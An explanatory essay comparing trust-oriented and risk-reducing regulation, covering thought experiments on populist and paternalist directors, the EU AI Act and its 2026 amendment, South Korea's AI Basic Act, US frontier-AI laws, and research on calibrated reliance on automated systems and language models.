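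*Regulation in Happyville* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) compares two well-meaning directors. A *populist* director maximises the residents' welfare according to their own beliefs, and therefore pays to clean up the water. A *paternalistic* director maximises their welfare according to the evidence, but may also pay for the clean-up, even though the water is safe, because residents change their behaviour in response to regulation.

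Bottled water shows how this could happen. *Risk Perceptions of Arsenic in Tap Water and Consumption of Bottled Water* found that people spend more on bottled water when they think their tap water is riskier. In France, bottled water costs about 100 times as much as tap water, according to *Modeling Quality and Price Perception in the Choice of Drinking Water* (Beaumais and Crastes dit Sourd, 2024).

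Suppose each Happyville resident spends $600 a year on bottled water and would go back to the tap after a clean-up. If the clean-up costs $500 per resident, the populist counts a net gain of $500 each ($1,000 − $500). The paternalist counts no health benefit, because the cancer risk is imaginary, but still finds a net gain of $100 each from the $600 saved on bottled water. If the clean-up costs $800 per resident, the populist would still build the treatment plant, but the paternalist would not.

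Fear is also unpleasant in itself. Partly for this reason, Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, assumes that well-being depends on both actual and perceived risk. If relief from worry is worth another $150 a year to each resident, the paternalist should be willing to spend up to $750 per head.

The same reasoning can justify a fraud. If the clean-up helps only by changing what residents believe, a fake treatment plant that costs $50 per head would produce the same $600 saving at a tenth of the price. But residents would then trust a plant that does nothing, and they would drink the water if a real contaminant entered it later. A real plant might remove that contaminant, so a director who expects new dangers has reason to pay extra for a real plant.

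The case for paying also depends on persuasion failing, because persuasion is much cheaper when it works. Portney's thought experiment assumes that it fails. *Designing a public regulation when risk perceptions differ comparing paternalism and populism* (Salanié and Treich, 2005) suggests that real authorities may fail to settle disputes about risk because they lack credibility. Such authorities may find it easier to build something than to persuade people.

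### When people are too confident

In a second imaginary town, Calmville, the water does make people ill, which costs each resident $500 a year. A clean-up would cost $300 per resident, or each resident could buy a $100 filter that works just as well. Nobody buys one, because everyone thinks the water is fine.

The populist director does nothing, because residents would pay nothing for a clean-up. The paternalist would gain $200 per resident by cleaning the water, but a warning might do better. If a campaign costs $10 per resident and everyone buys a filter in response, the gain is $390 per resident (500 − 100 − 10). The warning yields a larger gain than the clean-up if slightly more than half of the residents act on it.

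| Director | Happyville: safe water that people fear | Calmville: harmful water that people trust |
|---|---|---|
| Populist | Cleans the water if it costs less than $1,000 per head | Does nothing |
| Paternalist | Cleans the water if it costs less than $600 per head, leaving relief from worry aside | Warns people, or cleans the water if too few would listen |
| Wants trust only | Does whatever reassures people most cheaply, even if it is fake | Says nothing |

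A director who cares only about trust has no reason to act in Calmville, where trust is already high. A warning would lower it, and even a clean-up might make people ask what had been wrong with the water. Besides favouring labels over laboratories, the trust goal therefore gives the director a reason to keep quiet about a danger that residents could protect themselves against.

In *Regulating an agent with different beliefs*, Salanié and Treich (2002) find that in many situations the best change in policy depends on how far people's beliefs are from the truth, not on whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk. In *Beneficial safety decreases*, Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz (2010) model people who misjudge risk and end up taking more of it than they intend. A regulator who wants to maximise welfare should then sometimes make the surroundings "less safe" in common perception. A regulator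 who has to show rising trust would find that policy hard to defend.

### What people reward

All this assumes that the public rewards visible action. Two large studies test parts of that assumption, one on who wants regulation and the other on how people react to enforcement.

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) compared up to 57 countries and found more regulation where people trust each other less. It measured trust with a survey question on whether most people can be trusted. Differences in distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps required to open a business legally. The pattern did not hold within the group of poor countries. Within countries, people who distrusted others were more likely to want the government to take more responsibility, even after adjusting for age, gender, education and income.

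People in low-trust countries want more regulation even when they know their officials are corrupt. Aghion and colleagues explain this with a model in which dishonest entrepreneurs harm everyone else, for example by polluting, and dishonest officials sell permits for bribes. Their explanation differs from the one Edelman's work would suggest, that the public is content with any law at all.

Suppose everyone is dishonest, and each entrepreneur would earn between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, while doing 1.5 of harm to society. Without regulation, everyone starts a business, and society loses 1 per person (0.5 − 1.5). With regulation, officials make the most money by asking for a bribe of 0.5. Only the half of entrepreneurs who would earn more than that pay it. They earn 0.75 on average, so society's loss falls to 0.375 per person (0.5 × (0.75 − 1.5)). Voters who know that officials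 care only about bribes can still sensibly prefer corrupt regulation to none, because the bribe keeps out half the harmful businesses.

The surveys cannot show whether real voters reason this way or just find the idea of control comforting. They also concern business permits, wages and competition, not safety rules. But they count against the simple claim that more rules produce more trust, since the countries with more rules have less trust. In the model, distrust increases the demand for regulation, and regulation makes trust less likely to form. Strong public demand for AI laws may likewise reflect distrust of AI companies, and it does not mean people will trust those companies once the laws exist.

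The experiment by Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues tested how a regulator's enforcement affects people's trust in it. In 2021, 5,765 people in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and Norway read three fictional cases: a grower who sold vegetables with too much of a toxic pesticide, a bank that failed to monitor money laundering, and a hospital that lost patients' data to hackers. Some participants read nothing about the regulator's response. For the others, the researchers varied whether the regulator interpreted the rules strictly or flexibly, whether it imposed a high fine or only a warning, and whether it let the offender explain what had happened. Participants then rated the regulator's competence, honesty and concern for the public interest on a seven-point scale.

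Reading about enforcement did not significantly change trust overall. A high fine raised trust by 0.14 points compared with a warning, and a strict interpretation raised it by 0.13 compared with a flexible one. Letting the offender explain had no significant overall effect. Trust was 0.88 points higher in the Netherlands than in Israel, more than three times the combined effect of the high fine and strict interpretation.

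Enforcement of this kind is visible, and it can prevent harm by deterring other firms, so the weak effect makes it less likely that regulators can win trust through well-publicised penalties. It also means that visibility alone does not earn trust. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues see a practical benefit, because regulators need not worry much about public opinion when they choose a gentler style to improve firms' compliance.

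This experiment's results may not generalise far. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which information about enforcement did raise trust. Trust was already fairly high in most of the six countries, which left less room for it to rise, and some of the clearest effects appeared in Israel, where it was lowest. A single short story may also affect trust less than years of news about an agency. Every participant read about a failure, so the experiment could not show how people respond when a regulator prevents one.

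Neither study asked people to choose between a regulator with a prominent label and one with a better laboratory. The figures of 3 points of trust for labelling and 0.5 for testing are therefore still assumptions, and the Utrecht results suggest that a fine would add closer to 0.5 points. A regulator who needs to raise trust quickly has little reason to spend the budget on catching offenders, and will look for a cheaper way to reassure people.

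## What AI laws written to build trust require

A notice is among the easiest safety duties for a company to meet, because a line of text is enough to comply. If a trust goal favours visible measures, AI laws written to build trust can be expected to rely heavily on notices and labels. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act both list trust or trustworthiness among their purposes. California, New York and Illinois, by contrast, have passed laws aimed at severe harm from the most powerful AI models. The duties in these laws differ in whether ordinary users can see them and whether they change how often or how badly a system fails.

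### Notices and engineering in the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's visible duties are in Article 50. A company whose chatbot talks to the public must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Organisations that publish deepfakes (AI-made images, recordings or videos that seem real) must disclose that the material is artificial. Organisations that use AI to read people's emotions must tell those people.

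Article 50 also requires makers of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, to mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Ordinary viewers don't see the mark, but a social network could use it to attach a label.

The duties most likely to prevent failures are in Chapter III, which covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or form part of a medical device. Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must look for risks throughout a system's life and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. They must use relevant and representative data, check it for bias, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also design the system so that a person can supervise it, though supervision helps only if that person notices the system's errors. Almost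 none of this work would be visible to someone the system affects, such as a rejected job applicant.

Providers must put the CE marking on a high-risk system, its packaging or its documents as a visible sign that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit, the provider itself judges whether the system meets them. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, only biometric uses, such as face recognition, can currently require an outside assessor. The people a system affects may not see the mark, because a job applicant, for example, never sees the software on the employer's screen.

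The main duties, with their dates after the amendment, are as follows:

| Duty | What an ordinary person can see | How it could reduce harm | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop practices that the Act bans | Little, apart from missing products | Ends the practice | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for two new bans |
| Assess and reduce large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models | Little | Fewer or less serious failures | 2 August 2025 |
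| Tell people they are dealing with AI | A notice | People may take more care | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose deepfakes | A label | Fewer people may believe them | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI output for machines | Nothing | Others can detect fakes | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| Tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them | A notice | People can challenge mistakes | 2 December 2027 |
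| Manage risk, data, accuracy and robustness in high-risk systems | Almost nothing | Fewer or less serious failures | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Put the CE marking on high-risk systems | A mark | None by itself | The same two dates |

The Act does not set higher fines for breaching the visible duties. A large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, whether it fails to tell people they are talking to a chatbot or neglects the accuracy of its hiring software. The maximum for a banned practice is €35 million or 7%.

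The Act's purpose clause lists both uptake of AI and protection from harm as aims, and so does the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page. In the preamble to the July amendment, the European Union explains that Chapter III's high-risk requirements deal with bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, attacks by outsiders and lack of transparency. Uptake is therefore a purpose of the Act as a whole, but the stated purpose of its most demanding duties is to reduce risk.

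### South Korea's law on paper and in practice

South Korea's law took effect on 22 January 2026. Its full name covers the development of AI and, in one common translation, "the Creation of a Foundation for Trust", but the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) page has "trustworthiness" instead of "trust". The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) uses "trust" in one chapter heading and "trustworthiness" in another. We can't tell from the English title alone whether the law is about what people feel or how well systems work.

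Under its purpose clause, the Act is meant to protect human rights and dignity, improve the quality of life and strengthen national competitiveness. It is meant to do this through essential rules for the sound development of AI and "the establishment of trust", so trust is a means to these ends. This wording comes from a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The clause does not mention risk or safety, although protecting rights and dignity requires preventing some harm.

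The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) shows that most of the law's duties concern "high-impact AI", meaning systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in areas such as drinking water, nuclear facilities, health care, hiring and lending. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, explain results as far as is technically feasible, protect users and assign people to supervise the system. According to the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), they must also keep records of these measures for five years and post the main points of their plans, with the supervisors' names, on their premises or website. A careful customer could therefore see some evidence of work that would otherwise stay hidden.

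Very few products have to meet these duties. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, by the legal scholar Park (2026), describes how the Ministry of Science and ICT narrowed the law through guidelines and a decree, largely excluding systems that leave the final decision to a person. The ministry says few current uses now qualify apart from highly automated self-driving cars, and even those are exempt from some or all of the duties if they comply with the law for their sector. Park is not a neutral observer, having campaigned against an EU-style law and helped draft proposals to amend this one, but the ministry's statement supports the claim that the law covers few products.

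The law's safety duties for very large models are also narrow, applying only to systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, use state-of-the-art technology, and could have broad and serious effects. No Korean model had been trained with that much computation when Park wrote.

The notice and labelling duties, however, apply to ordinary generative AI services, so for most Korean AI companies in 2026, the regulatory part of the law is mainly a duty to inform people. The ministry wanted to spare industry a heavy burden, and notices burden companies little enough that it could keep them. That is enough to explain the result, even if the ministry had no preference for visible measures.

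Some of these notices are barely visible. A company may put the advance notice in its terms of use or a user manual. Park explains that a service's name and logo on the screen can serve as the label while people are using it. The rules are stricter for content that people download or share, which needs either a visible sign or a machine-readable mark. Deepfakes need a sign that people can recognise.

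In one clear example of a politician asking for visibility, the chair of the parliamentary science committee told the ministry to require at least one visible or audible sign alongside any machine-readable mark. Park finds no sound justification for forcing such signs on users who already know they are using AI. But downloaded content also reaches people who don't know it is AI-generated, and a hidden code doesn't tell them unless software reads it. The chair's request could have come from concern about deception as easily as from a wish to be seen acting.

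The ministry's definition of a "user" also affects who gets the information. Suppose a developer sells hiring software to a company that uses it to screen applicants. Under the EU's law, the developer and the company both have duties that protect the applicant. Under the Korean guidelines, the company is the protected user. The developer must tell the company, which probably already knows, that the software uses AI, but nobody has to tell the applicant. Park argues that the law in this form protects hospitals and railway companies instead of patients and passengers, although the guidelines do recommend considering the people affected.

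The penalties give some support to the idea that trust-building laws favour visible measures. According to Shin & Kim, a company can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for failing to give advance notice. If it neglects the high-impact duties, the ministry must first order it to correct the problem, and Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) confirms that a fine follows only if the company ignores the order. A missing notice can therefore cost a company money sooner than a missing risk plan. But a missing label also leads only to a corrective order, and a label is at least as visible as a notice in the terms of use.

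The law asks companies only to make an effort to assess how high-impact AI affects people's rights, and there is no penalty for skipping the assessment. It also tells public bodies to give priority to products that have had one. This could still work well where the state is a large customer.

These penalties don't matter much yet because the ministry has suspended most investigations and fines for at least a year, as part of what the US International Trade Administration calls its "minimum regulation" approach. Until the suspension ends, the ministry will investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. Enforcement in the law's first year therefore depends more on how serious the harm is than on how visible the duty is.

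### Laws against catastrophe

South Korea's duties for very large models drew partly on SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. As Park notes, legislators later revived the idea in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026.

In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature warns that, without care, advanced AI could create catastrophic risks through hacking, biological attacks or loss of human control. It also lists public trust, alongside accountability and competition, among the benefits of greater transparency. The law therefore aims to reduce risk, but legislators also hoped it would build some trust.

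The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing such risks. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who report dangers.

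None of this limits how dangerous a model may be. Each large company writes its own plan, and the state can penalise the company for breaking its promises. The plan is public, but few chatbot users will read it. Its likely readers are officials, researchers, journalists and the company's own staff, who may recognise a weak plan or notice that the company isn't following it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses much the same method from 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, also requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state had required this before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*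 (2026).

An audit can show whether a company follows its plan, but how much this reduces risk depends on how well the plan works. If the plan is useless, even perfect compliance won't reduce the risk. Suppose instead that following the plan halves the risk of disaster, and the company follows it 60% of the time. The risk falls to 70% of its original level (1 − 0.5 × 0.6). If the prospect of an audit raises compliance to 90%, the risk falls to 55%, about a fifth lower than without the audit.

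Disclosure is thus as important to the laws against catastrophe as to the laws that name trust as a goal, but the information goes to different people. A chatbot notice is for someone deciding whether to believe an answer, while an incident report goes to an official who may be able to prevent the next incident. The American laws are also narrower. A hiring system that rejects thousands of qualified people would not cause a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it, but the AI Act's high-risk duties cover such systems.

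### The delay of July 2026

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The July amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 50 kept its date of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. An employer's chatbot must therefore already identify itself as AI, but the maker of the employer's hiring software has until December 2027 to meet the accuracy requirement.

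A legislature that cared mainly about being seen to act would choose that order. The European Union gives a different reason in the amendment's preamble. It says that the technical standards for high-risk systems, the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing compliance were all late, and that applying the duties on time would have raised costs too much.

The standards matter because the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy without giving a number. A standard can specify what the maker of a medical device should measure and how. But standards are optional under EU product law, and companies may show in other ways that they comply. Companies could have met the duties without standards, though at greater expense and with less certainty. The legislators therefore chose lower costs for companies over earlier protection, and the preamble contains no estimate of the harm the delay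 might allow.

An invented example shows what such an estimate would need. A hiring system screens 10,000 applicants a month and wrongly rejects 2% of them, or 200 people. If the high-risk duties would cut these errors by a quarter, a 16-month delay means 800 more wrongful rejections (50 × 16). If companies would have complied so poorly without standards that errors fell by only 5%, the delay means 160 more (10 × 16). The case for waiting is stronger in the second situation, particularly if good standards arrive by the new date.

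The harm may also outlast the delay. A high-risk system already on the market before the new date does not have to meet the duties unless its design changes significantly, and its maker can keep selling new copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. If the hiring system stays in use for five more years without a significant design change, the larger estimate grows by another 3,000 wrongful rejections (50 a month for 60 months).

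### What the order of the dates can show

Legislators might have put notices first simply because they were ready first. A company can tell people they are talking to a machine without settling how to measure accuracy in many industries. The European Commission had also published guidelines on Article 50, and a voluntary code of practice on marking AI content was available.

The order of the dates is therefore weak evidence about motives. Suppose a legislature that preferred visible measures would produce this order 90% of the time, and one that cared only about harm but lacked standards would produce it 80% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should now give the first a probability of 53% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)).

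The amendment also added two bans, one on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and one on those that make child sexual abuse material. From 2 December 2026, companies may not supply a system designed for either purpose. They also may not supply one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material if it lacks reasonable safeguards, such as training the system to refuse or filtering its output. The preamble justifies the first ban by the psychological and other harm to victims and the second by the threat to children, with no mention of public confidence in either case.

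The bans could also win public approval, since "nudification" apps cause harm that victims can see and describe. But most of the safeguards they require are engineering that the public doesn't see, and legislators demanded them without waiting for technical standards. In the preamble, they instead call for measures that match the state of the art and demonstrably work. A legislature can therefore impose a broad technical duty quickly when it considers the harm urgent.

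The amendment also delayed some visible measures. From August 2026, employers would have had to tell applicants when a high-risk system helped to decide about them, and providers would have had to use the CE marking. Both duties moved to the later dates with the rest of the high-risk rules. Legislators who wanted to impress the public could have kept the notice to applicants, because an employer needs no accuracy standard to disclose that it uses AI. Missing technical standards therefore cannot fully explain the delay, although employers might still have needed guidance on which systems counted as high-risk.

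The amendment's grace period for marking AI output is harder to interpret. It gave makers of generative AI already on the market before August 2026 until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. Delaying one of the Article 50 duties seems to count against a preference for transparency, although users can't see these marks, and the visible notices in the same article got no such extension. The EU's stated reason was again practical, to let companies adapt without disrupting the market.

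Two smaller changes do not fit clearly on either side. Companies that conclude that a listed AI system is not high-risk must still enter it in an EU database, but under the amendment they report less there, which leaves outsiders with less information to use. The amendment also weakened a duty on staff training, a measure that users would hardly notice. Companies once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding without guaranteeing any particular level.

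A wish to lower compliance costs explains more of these choices than a preference for visible measures does. The aim of increasing AI use may still have influenced them, because expensive duties keep products off the market. If so, a law meant to build trust can lose duties that reduce risk even when nobody prefers visible measures such as labels. Legislators who need more AI in use will find it hard to enforce an expensive safety rule on time, whether or not the public can see the rule.

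### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that in the AI Act, the EU treats an AI system as trustworthy once its risks are acceptable. They call this too simple an idea of trust, and they think the EU oversells what its law can achieve. People's trust may not match how trustworthy the systems in use are.

Suppose a system for screening job applicants wrongly rejects 1% of the majority group, who make up 80% of applicants, and 6% of a minority group, who make up the rest. Overall, it wrongly rejects 2% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6%). If its provider judges 2% acceptable, the system passes, even though minority applicants are six times as likely to be wrongly rejected and so have more reason to worry. The Act's rules on biased data should make the provider look for this difference, but they do not specify how small it must be or give applicants a say in deciding that.

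A pass-or-fail test also hides differences between the systems that pass. If the limit were a 2% error rate, a system with a rate of 0.1% and one with 1.9% would carry the same CE marking, even though the first deserves much more trust. Any minimum standard has this weakness, including those for car brakes and electric plugs, and can still prevent harm. The weakness becomes a problem when people use the mark to judge how far they can depend on a particular system.

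In *Regulating for Trust*, Tamò-Larrieux, Guitton and colleagues (2024) ask which sources of trust a law can influence. Drawing on research about automation, they identify 16 factors that affect trust in AI. They expect regulation to influence trust more when it controls the tasks AI may perform than when it tries to make people aware of their own complacency. The AI Act does both, banning some uses of AI and requiring providers to help supervisors stay aware that they may rely on a system too readily. On this analysis, the bans are likely to do more to build trust than the awareness requirement, even though that requirement is directly about trust.

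Angel objects that lawmakers who look for trustworthiness in a system overlook the company behind it. The concern is that people learn to trust a certified product and stop asking whether its maker deserves trust. The CE marking is open to this criticism because it is placed on the product and doesn't show how the company treats its customers. The duties behind the mark are less open to it because they fall on the provider, which must run a quality management system and monitor the product after its sale.

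Maggetti, whose earlier work with Busuioc warned against manufactured trust, has since argued for building distrust into regulation. Parts of the new laws already do something like this. Illinois will send in independent auditors, and California protects employees who report their employers. The July amendment allows the EU's AI Office to enter companies' premises, examine their records, question their staff and seal their offices during an inspection. These powers cover large platforms and systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company. A company can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate. The AI Office must also publish its findings against companies, including their names.

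Such powers can prevent harm even if they make nobody more confident, and publishing breaches may well reduce confidence. A regulator that aims to raise trust would therefore have a reason to use these powers sparingly. One that aims for trust to match how trustworthy companies are would welcome a fall in trust when a company's conduct justified it.

Defenders of the AI Act can answer many of these critics by pointing to its requirements. A provider that tests for errors, corrects biased data and protects its system from attack will probably supply a safer product. The Act's text supports this defence, which would hold even if the EU removed the word "trust" from the law. The defence is weaker against the charge that the EU oversells the Act. The EU has presented it as a guarantee of trustworthy AI since 2024, but until December 2027, makers of hiring and lending systems do not have to meet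 the requirements that would justify that description.

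## How people decide how far to rely on an automated system

An employer who buys hiring software that meets every legal requirement still has to decide which of its recommendations to accept. Psychologists and engineers studied such decisions decades before chatbots existed, mostly among pilots and factory operators. They distinguish between how much people trust a system and how well people can tell its good outputs from its bad ones, while opinion polls merge the two.

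### Misuse, disuse and the trust model

In a 1997 article, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished *misuse*, which is relying on automation too much, from *disuse*, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused a faulty navigation system, letting the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. An example of disuse is the rejection of automatic controllers by some paper-mill operators.

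Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse on false alarms, which designers often allow because they forget how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and an alarm detects 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of normal hours. Operators will hear about ten false alarms for every real one. They can reasonably stop responding to every alarm, but they will eventually ignore a real fault.

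Most current research on trust in AI builds on a model from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See. In this model, people base trust on three kinds of information. *Performance* is what the system does and how reliably it has done it, *process* is how it works, and *purpose* is why its designers built it. For a tool that reads X-rays, these would be its past error rate, its method, and the patients and diseases it was designed for.

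People seldom work through this information carefully. They also judge by category, such as when they trust an engineer they have never met because engineers need qualifications. Seals and certificates mainly influence this kind of judgement. People also react emotionally, and Lee and See consider emotion the most powerful influence. Appearance affected trust in studies of websites, where photographs, cool colours and a balanced layout changed how much people trusted a site, although none of these has an obvious link to how well the site works.

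How far people rely on a system depends on their trust in it, their workload, the risk, the effort of using it and their confidence in their own ability. In one study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew well than in an unfamiliar one. Someone who trusts a system and intends to use it may still lack the time to switch it on.

Reliance in turn affects trust, because people learn about many systems only by using them. An operator who distrusts an automatic pump controller and runs the pump by hand will not notice if the controller improves. An operator who trusts it may check it less often, miss its occasional faults and come to trust it more. Two people with slightly different first impressions can therefore end up with very different levels of trust in the same system.

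Trust also adjusts slowly. Suppose a software update cuts the level of trust a system deserves from 90 to 60 on a 100-point scale, and a user whose trust starts at 90 closes a third of the remaining gap each week. The user's trust will be 80 after one week, 73 after two and 69 after three, so the user trusts the system too much the whole time.

Lee and See advised engineers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". Many recent studies of chatbots and medical AI use their framework.

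### Three users and 100 answers

Trust can match a system's average performance without matching its performance in any particular case. Lee and See call this average match *calibration*. They use *resolution* for how finely trust varies with the system's capability, and *specificity* for whether it varies by function and over time. Researchers who study AI answers usually measure *discrimination*, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

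Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, and 80 are right. Anna accepts them all. Ben accepts 80 at random because he has heard that the system is right 80% of the time. Chloe checks the answers and accepts 76 right ones and 5 wrong ones.

| User | Right answers accepted, out of 80 | Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | Total accepted | Difference between the two acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
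| Anna | 80 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 100 | 0 points |
| Ben | 64 (80%) | 16 (80%) | 80 | 0 points |
| Chloe | 76 (95%) | 5 (25%) | 81 | 70 points |

Anna relies on the system most but does not discriminate between good and bad answers. Chloe relies on it less overall, and she is the only one of the three whose reliance depends on the quality of each answer. Ben's acceptance rate exactly matches the system's accuracy, yet he is no better than Anna at spotting errors.

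Ben may even do worse than Anna. If each of them replaces rejected answers with their own and gets half of those right, Anna has 80 correct answers, Ben has 74 (64 + 10) and Chloe has about 85 (76 + 9.5). Someone who can't tell good answers from bad ones, and who would be right less often than the system, should accept everything. The 20 errors that Anna lets through therefore don't prove that she is careless.

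A survey of average trust would show almost no difference between these three users. Anna and Ben could both truthfully say that the system's answers are 80% likely to be right. Chloe might be 95% sure of each answer she accepts and think each one she rejects is 20% likely to be right, but her average across all answers could still be 81%.

### Measuring calibration

Researchers can separate the three by asking about every answer. To measure calibration, they group answers by how confident the user was and compare that confidence with the share that were right:

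calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |average confidence − share right|

If Anna and Ben say 80% every time, their calibration error is zero. Chloe's is about one percentage point, because 94% of the answers she accepts (76/81) and 21% of those she rejects (4/19) are right. On this measure alone, Anna and Ben score slightly better than Chloe, even though they cannot spot an error.

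A second measure is therefore needed. A common one is the chance that a user is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Anna and Ben score 0.5, and Chloe scores 0.85.

Some experimenters measure what people do instead of what they say. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 participants used a chatbot to take a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. Researchers planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies and counted how many reached the participants' finished work. According to a summary of the results in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), people who relied too much often copied whole paragraphs and failed to read the task properly. Some accepted false information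 even after hesitating over it, so doubt does not always lead people to check.

Questionnaires are cheaper, and their designers increasingly warn against treating a high score as a good one. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) used surveys of 938 people about police facial recognition and face-scan payments to work out how to interpret one trust scale. It treats the answer "I trust it completely" as a sign of possible overtrust. This is sensible, but participants had only watched a short video about each technology, and a score can't show how much trust a particular system deserves.

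*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) has the same difficulty. It surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about chatbots' plausible but false statements. Among those who used chatbots, 49% said such errors had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. The 49% could include people who were already sceptical as well as people who should have become sceptical. Some participants said they relied on chatbots for everyday questions but not for important ones, a sensible distinction that an average would not show.

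### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Engineers have often hoped that a system's explanations would expose its mistakes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot. The researchers had prepared its replies using real AI products. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it had an explanation and whether it had links to sources.

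Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links made them more likely to accept right answers, though by less than explanations did, and less likely to accept wrong ones. People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. This finding is less certain because only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers had not assigned them at random.

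Getting users to accept more answers, right and wrong alike, is useful only if most answers are right. Suppose an explanation raises the acceptance rate for both kinds by 10 percentage points. If 80 answers in 100 are right, users accept 8 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones. If only 20 are right, they accept 2 more right and 8 more wrong. Users distinguish right answers from wrong ones equally well in both cases.

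Information helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it differs between the two and they can see the difference. A fluent explanation can accompany either. A link is more useful because a reader can follow it and find that the source does not support the answer. However, Ryser and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted AI output with references even when the references were invented, and trusted it less once they checked them. Links can reassure readers who never follow them, just as a fluent explanation does.

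How far people rely on a system also depends on how much effort it takes to check its advice. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research which found that explanations reduce overreliance only when they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than simply accepting it. A maze solution does this if the reader can trace the route with a finger, but a long medical explanation may not, because a patient would need medical training to find a flaw in it.

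Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, propose abandoning after-the-fact explanations as a way to win users' trust. Instead, they want qualified experts to test AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Such testing would give patients better grounds for trusting a system overall, but they still would not know whether a particular diagnosis was wrong.

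### What a language model's confidence can add

A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, and these carry some information about which answers are likely to be wrong. Users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information users miss. They asked 301 Americans to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. They used 350 multiple-choice questions each for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 336 trivia questions for a version of GPT-4o. The models had answered between 50% and 63% of these questions correctly.

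In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations and generally overestimated how accurate the models were. They also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own probabilities did. Steyvers and colleagues call the first difference the calibration gap and the second the discrimination gap.

The other 179 participants read explanations of three lengths, with low, medium or high stated confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. When the stated confidence matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed.

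The length of an answer only shifts users' average trust. Wording matched to the system's confidence helps users tell right answers from wrong ones because it changes from one answer to the next. If a company added "I may be wrong" to every reply, users might trust the system less overall, but the warning would not help them find the errors.

Matching a system's wording to the model's confidence helps users only to the extent that the confidence is accurate. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the tested models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but their answers were right 79% of the time, and their overconfidence grew as questions became harder. Subtracting nine points from every stated figure would correct the average but still leave users too confident on hard questions. The researchers also suggest that training models on users' preferences may worsen overconfidence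 if users prefer a confident tone.

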